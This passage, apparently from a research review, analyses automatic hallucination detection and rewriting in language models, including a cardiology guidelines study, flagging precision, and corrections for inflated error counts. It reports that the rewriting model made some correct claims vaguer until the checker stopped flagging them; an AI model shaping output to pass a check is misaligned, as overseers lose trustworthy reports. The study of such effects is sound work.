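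Mulakkayala and colleagues can't say how many of the edits to clean answers did damage, because the annotators may have missed some errors. Their main measure doesn't show this either, because it records whether three language models judged that each repaired answer still contained a hallucination. Deletion scored best with all three judges, and an empty answer would have scored even better. An over-flagging judge can also hide a real improvement. Gemma-2-27B, one of the three, accepted only 2.3% of the clean answers before any repair, so it flagged nearly everything. With Gemma as the judge, deletion improved the score by only 4 percentage points, compared with 39 with Qwen.

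The system flagged a claim if Qwen gave it a probability of being supported below 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have avoided 451 false flags but also lost 83 correct ones. The original threshold is therefore better only if leaving one unsupported claim in place is worse than making about five needless edits.

The clearest evidence that automatic correction can do harm comes from a cardiology study. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1 mini rejected, for up to three rounds. They repeated this three times with each of four search methods and then audited all 606 claims rejected in the first round.

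| What the audit found | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines | 235 |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guidelines did not directly contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Only the first row counts as true hallucinations, so precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on the search method. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 14,274 claims, and a doctor's blind review of 100 of them suggests that about 3.2% of all accepted claims, or roughly 450, were wrong. On those figures, the model wrongly rejected only about 2% of the correct claims. About half of its flags were still wrong, because only about 5% of all the claims contained an error.

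Many of the 606 were the same claims repeated in different runs. Grouping them leaves 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were hallucinations and 101 were not. The rewriting cleanly corrected 38 of the 59. It also turned 15 of the 101 into errors, and all 15 had originally agreed with the guidelines. It made other correct claims vaguer until the checker stopped flagging them.

A correct flag led to an error being removed 64% of the time, and a false flag led to one being created 15% of the time. If creating an error does as much harm as removing one does good, automatic rewriting helps on balance when precision is above roughly 19%. The cardiology system's precision is above that threshold, but at 2% prevalence, none of the citation checkers in the first table would reach it if their flags triggered rewriting with the same success rates.

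Masimov and colleagues report 49 genuine errors, found in only 1.7% of the final answers, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them. The 1.7% should be treated as a minimum, because it includes only claims that GPT-4.1 mini still rejected at the end and leaves out wrong claims that it had accepted.

Asking a second model to confirm each flag would help somewhat. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 606 claims, it also rejected 383 of them, including 234 of the 284 hallucinations. Rewriting only the claims that both models rejected would have raised precision from 47% to 61% and avoided 173 false flags, but left 50 hallucinations uncorrected.

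### Inflated counts

Researchers often use detectors to measure how much a model hallucinates. If they count every flag as a hallucination, false alarms inflate the result. In the cardiology study, they would have counted 606 hallucinations in the first round instead of 284, and 76 in the final answers, including 27 correct claims that the checker kept rejecting.

Over-flagging inflates error counts more when errors are rarer. Qwen flagged 23.4% of the reviews in *HalluPeer*, but only 1.7% contained a hallucination, so counting its flags would give almost 14 times the true number of reviews with hallucinations.

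It is possible to correct for this if the detector's recall and false positive rate are known:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

The correction becomes unreliable when *F* is much larger than the true prevalence. Suppose Qwen flags 23.4% of the reviews at another conference. If its recall is still 100% and its false positive rate is still 22.1%, the estimated prevalence is 1.7%. If the false positive rate there is really 20%, the estimate should be about 4%, and if it is 24%, the formula gives a negative number. Claude's count needs much less correction. Claude flagged 20 reviews in a set with 20 hallucinations because its three false alarms happened to cancel its three misses.
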